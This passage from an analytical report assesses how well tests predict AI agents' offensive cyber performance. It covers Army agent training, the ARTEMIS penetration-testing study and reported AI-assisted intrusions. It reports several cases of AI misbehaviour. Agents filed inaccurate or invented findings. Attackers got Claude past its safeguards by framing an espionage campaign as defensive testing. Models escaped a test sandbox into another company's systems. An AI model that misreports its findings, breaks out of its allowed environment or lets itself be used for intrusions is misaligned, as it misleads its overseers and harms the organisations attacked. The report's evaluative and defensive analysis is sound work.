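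Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, describes how it trains AI agents in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. Each agent has a work role and a job qualification record. It trains to the same standard as people in that role, then goes on a mission while a person watches. If it makes a mistake, the staff teach it the right method and it trains again. People remain responsible for all decisions about risk.

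*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that by October, the task force had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Agents practise in a sandbox before they work on the Army's network, and the command gradually relaxes their restrictions. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may eventually do without supervision. At the time, a person still oversaw all the agents' work.

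Human analysts can progress in a similar way. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Cyber Education* proposes that senior courses prepare analysts to work unsupervised and to supervise junior colleagues.

The Army's approach has a clear advantage over relying on a test score, because supervised missions provide evidence about the actual job and the board can approve one task without approving every task in the role. But the public accounts give no pass marks, error rates or results from people who took the same tests. Eubank told the October conference that an agent could do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. That comparison leaves out how accurate the work was and how long people spent checking it.

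An analyst who learns from a mistake normally keeps their other skills, but changing an agent's model or instructions to fix one error may introduce another. After such a change, the agent should repeat its earlier tests as well as the task it failed.

### What a certificate leaves untested

No exam covers a whole job. An employer who hires a certified analyst assumes the person can also use a browser, notice that a machine belongs to a hospital and ask a manager before switching it off. This is usually reasonable because most people who can pass the exam can do these things too. The employer can also rely on references, an interview and the prospect of disciplinary action.

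An agent may pass a human exam without having the other skills expected of a person who passes it. Sühr and colleagues warn of "false certification", in which people trust an AI system too much because it passed a human exam. They mention models that took the US bar exam, and three lawyers whom a court punished for citing cases that an AI system had invented. There is little reason to test human lawyers for inventing cases, because few would.

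A qualification for agents therefore has to include tests that a human exam can leave out. To test an agent for the job of host analyst, examiners might put a hospital's server among the suspicious machines, give two conflicting instructions, or make a command fail without an error message. They could then check whether the agent asks for help, stays within its permitted network and reports the failure accurately. They would also have to test the agent on the graphical programs that the job requires, even if it did very well at reverse engineering.

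The certificate should name the model version, scaffold, tools and permissions that the examiners tested. If the Army later replaced the model, the certificate would not be evidence that the new agent could do the job. An untested weakness can also spread much further among agents than among people. Fifty copies of one agent could all make the same mistake at once, while fifty analysts with the same certificate have different habits and may catch each other's errors.

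## What a result in a range says about real networks

A player's score in a range can help predict how well that player will do on real networks. How well a score predicts later performance is called its predictive validity. Researchers can measure it by testing the same players first in the range and then on real networks. The score is a useful forecast if players who do well in the range mostly do well on real networks too.

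There is little evidence of this kind for human trainees, since few researchers have followed them into their jobs. With agents, another problem is that scores can be too similar to predict which agent would do better elsewhere. Both Astra models, for example, solve Zero Energy almost every time.

### What a real network adds

Real networks differ from ranges in several ways, some of which make an attack easier. The table shows how each difference is likely to change the results of an attacker who did well in a range. Most of the entries are reasoned guesses, because researchers have measured few of these effects separately.

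| What a real network adds | Human attacker | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown layout with thousands of machines | Worse: one person can't check everything, though experience helps in choosing targets | Mixed: more dead ends, but several copies can search at once |
| Neglected machines and forgotten passwords | Better | Better |
| Staff who respond | Worse | Worse, perhaps by more, because agents tend to be noisy |
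| Legal limits | Worse for a hired tester, who must leave some machines alone; little change for a criminal | Much the same, but the model may also refuse, or its developer may block the account |
| Mistakes that can't be undone | Worse: caution takes time | Worse: there is no fresh copy for the next attempt |
| Weeks of work | Better: more time to learn the network and rest | Mixed: the agent doesn't tire, but may lose track of what it found earlier |

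A large, ordinary network may be easier to get into than a small, carefully hardened range, partly because it has more machines. Suppose one machine in a thousand still has its factory password. A network of 8,000 would have about eight such machines, while a range of 50 built to the same standard would have a 95% chance of having none.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

The most direct comparison on a real network is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025). The researchers paid ten professional penetration testers, people who break into systems with permission and report the weaknesses. The target was a large university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Each tester got a student's login and a Kali Linux machine, and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

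Several AI agents worked from the same kind of machine. The researchers built one of the scaffolds, ARTEMIS, themselves. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model starts helper agents, keeps notes and a task list, and summarises its progress so it can work for many hours. A separate component tries to reproduce each weakness before reporting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

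Players earned points for the severity of each weakness and for how technically difficult it was to find and exploit. These are some of the 15 results:

| Player | Reports | Valid reports | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human tester | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
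| Lowest-scoring human tester | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |

The better version of ARTEMIS, which combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on how entries were scored. It would also have come second if scored on severity alone and third on difficulty alone, whereas the overall winner would have dropped to fourth on severity alone.

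The agents' reports were false much more often. The ten people submitted 71 reports, and only two were rejected, one of them as a duplicate. The better version of ARTEMIS had two of its 11 reports rejected, and the other version had five of 11 rejected. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked because the server had replied with a success code. The login had failed, and the server had sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, which a person would have seen immediately.

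The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Lin and colleagues emphasise that some versions cost $18 an hour, but the $18 version came seventh. Over ten hours, each valid report cost about $30 from the $18 version, $66 from the $59 version and $87 from the average person at $60 an hour. The agents' figures exclude the cost of the researcher who watched each session and could stop it, and of the time staff spent checking false reports.

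### Screens and command lines

Graphical interfaces were a serious problem for ARTEMIS. Eight of the ten people found they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS found the same page but had trouble using it, so it reported minor faults in the page's settings and moved on.

The command line also had an advantage. Six people broke into a server through its modern web page, but nobody broke into an older server with the same weakness, because their browsers would not load its outdated page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into the older server from the command line. This difference would not have appeared in a range where every page opens in a current browser.

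The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that it had missed but people had found. With the hints, it found each one at least once. As with the agents in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, its main difficulty seems to have been recognising weaknesses rather than exploiting them.

### How far the university result goes

The machines were real, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore shows that agents can find weaknesses in a large, untidy network, but not whether they could do so unnoticed. Most professional tests last one or two weeks, so ten hours may have favoured the player who could start several searches at once.

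The study also used only one network and had too few players for reliable statistics. Lin and colleagues write that they designed a second version of their scaffold after comparing an agent's work with a strong human participant's. If they tested that version, it may have suited this network unusually well.

The study does offer a small test of predictive validity, because three of the setups also have scores on Cybench, a collection of CTF challenges:

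| Setup | Cybench challenges solved | Score on the university network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

With the same model, ARTEMIS and CyAgent were almost equal on the CTF challenges, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent on the real network. CyAgent did slightly better on that network with the model that had the lower CTF score. Three setups are far too few to estimate a correlation. A plausible explanation is that notes, summaries and helper agents make little difference to a short puzzle on one machine but a big difference to ten hours of work on thousands of machines, and CyAgent stopped after less than two hours.

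A long range with many machines should predict performance on real networks better than a CTF does, because it uses more of the skills needed there. Researchers would have to run the same setups on a range and on several real networks to find out how much better. Lin and colleagues suggest building working copies of real environments, which would also let others repeat the test.

### What newer models have changed

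All the models in the ARTEMIS study date from 2025. In March 2026 the UK's NCSC reported that no public model had completed a realistic simulated attack on a company. Over 18 months, the best had gone from completing almost none of the steps to more than half, at about £65 per attempt, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Mythos Preview completed such an attack in April 2026, and the Astra models have since solved a much harder range.

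A current model would therefore very probably find more on the university network than ARTEMIS did. How many false reports it would make and how well it would handle graphical pages are harder to predict. Lin and colleagues expect agents that can operate a screen to overcome many of these problems. The 2025 ranking is best read as a minimum for what agents can do on such a network today.

Models that anyone can download have improved too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the British and American governments tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. On the 32-step corporate range, it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5 steps.

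### Attacks on real organisations

Some evidence comes from real attacks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected and stopped. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group passed the attacks off to Claude as defensive testing, used the model against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people made a few important decisions.

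Claude also exaggerated some findings and invented others, so the attackers had to check its work. The ARTEMIS researchers had to do the same, which suggests that false reports are a weakness of agents from that period rather than a quirk of one test.

A few successes among about 30 targets can't be used as a success rate to predict the next attack. The attackers chose the targets and may have tried much harder on some than on others. Anthropic also stopped the campaign before the attackers had finished. The company can only report attacks that use its own models and that it notices.

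Undetected attacks can distort a measured success rate. Suppose a company detects ten campaigns, four of which succeeded. If attackers ran another ten that nobody noticed, all successful, the true rate would be 70%. If they instead ran 90 more that failed too early for anyone to notice, it would be 4%. Ranges don't have this problem, because evaluators know about every attempt.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intrusions by attackers who used agent software made for security testing. One confirmed intrusion is enough to show that agents can work outside ranges, and these cases strengthen the evidence that they do. But as with earlier reports, a growing number of reports could mean more attacks, better detection or both.

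Models have also reached real systems by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated and had entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the models obtained credentials and found a previously unknown flaw. Martin reports similar incidents with models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, and says most involved basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords.

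So far, though, the number of attacks has not visibly risen along with range scores. The NCSC had not detected any attack by a fully autonomous AI system when the government announced its "Cyber Shield" programme, according to Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by November experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

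This doesn't refute the range results, because a range measures only what happens when somebody gives a capable agent a target and lets it attack. The number of real attacks also depends on who has access to such an agent, whether its safeguards work and whether the attacker has anything to gain. Some attacks may go unnoticed, or defenders may not realise that an AI carried them out. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects the number of incidents to rise in the coming months.

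### How the NCSC read the Zero Energy results

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day they came out, in the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic security standards. But it warns against taking the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the post.

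This is a reasonable reading of a test with one small network, no cloud systems and nobody responding to the attacks. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which is true of the models' abilities, since more time or better prompts might have helped them. But their chances against a real company could be lower than in the test, because a company may have staff who respond, and it wouldn't give the attacker an accidental head start.

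The NCSC's first advice is to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet and to patch the rest within hours instead of days. Zero Energy is only indirect evidence for this, because the models effectively started inside the network. But keeping intruders out matters more if an intruder is likely to take over everything. The ARTEMIS study supports the advice more directly, since both people and agents found outdated software and default passwords on a real network.

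The test is more relevant to the NCSC's advice about the rest of the network, which includes tested backups, practice in responding to incidents, and stronger logins, especially for privileged accounts. Stronger logins could make it harder for an intruder to move between machines, as the models did in the range. But Zero Energy can't show how much any one of these measures would have helped, because AISI didn't test the models with and without each one.

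The NCSC also thinks such attacks would probably be detectable. Zero Energy didn't test this, but the NCSC had described agents as noisy in March, and some actions on the university network were suspicious enough that staff would normally have blocked them. But CISA's tests on real organisations showed that detection only helps if somebody acts on it, so an agent's noise does little to protect an organisation that can't respond at night or at weekends.

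The NCSC expects downloadable models to have comparable abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they are four to six months behind the best models. That would matter because attackers can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves, and no company can block their account. Kimi K3 solved the older corporate range once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. That makes the forecast plausible, although it is a much weaker result than solving Zero Energy every time.

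The NCSC therefore considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. Most of its advice is old and would also help against human attackers, so an organisation loses little by following it even if the forecast is wrong. Patching within hours is the hardest part to follow, because a hasty update can break a working system and a small company may have nobody available to install it. Such a company may do better to take its older systems off the internet, which the NCSC also recommends for any that the company can't scan, patch or monitor.
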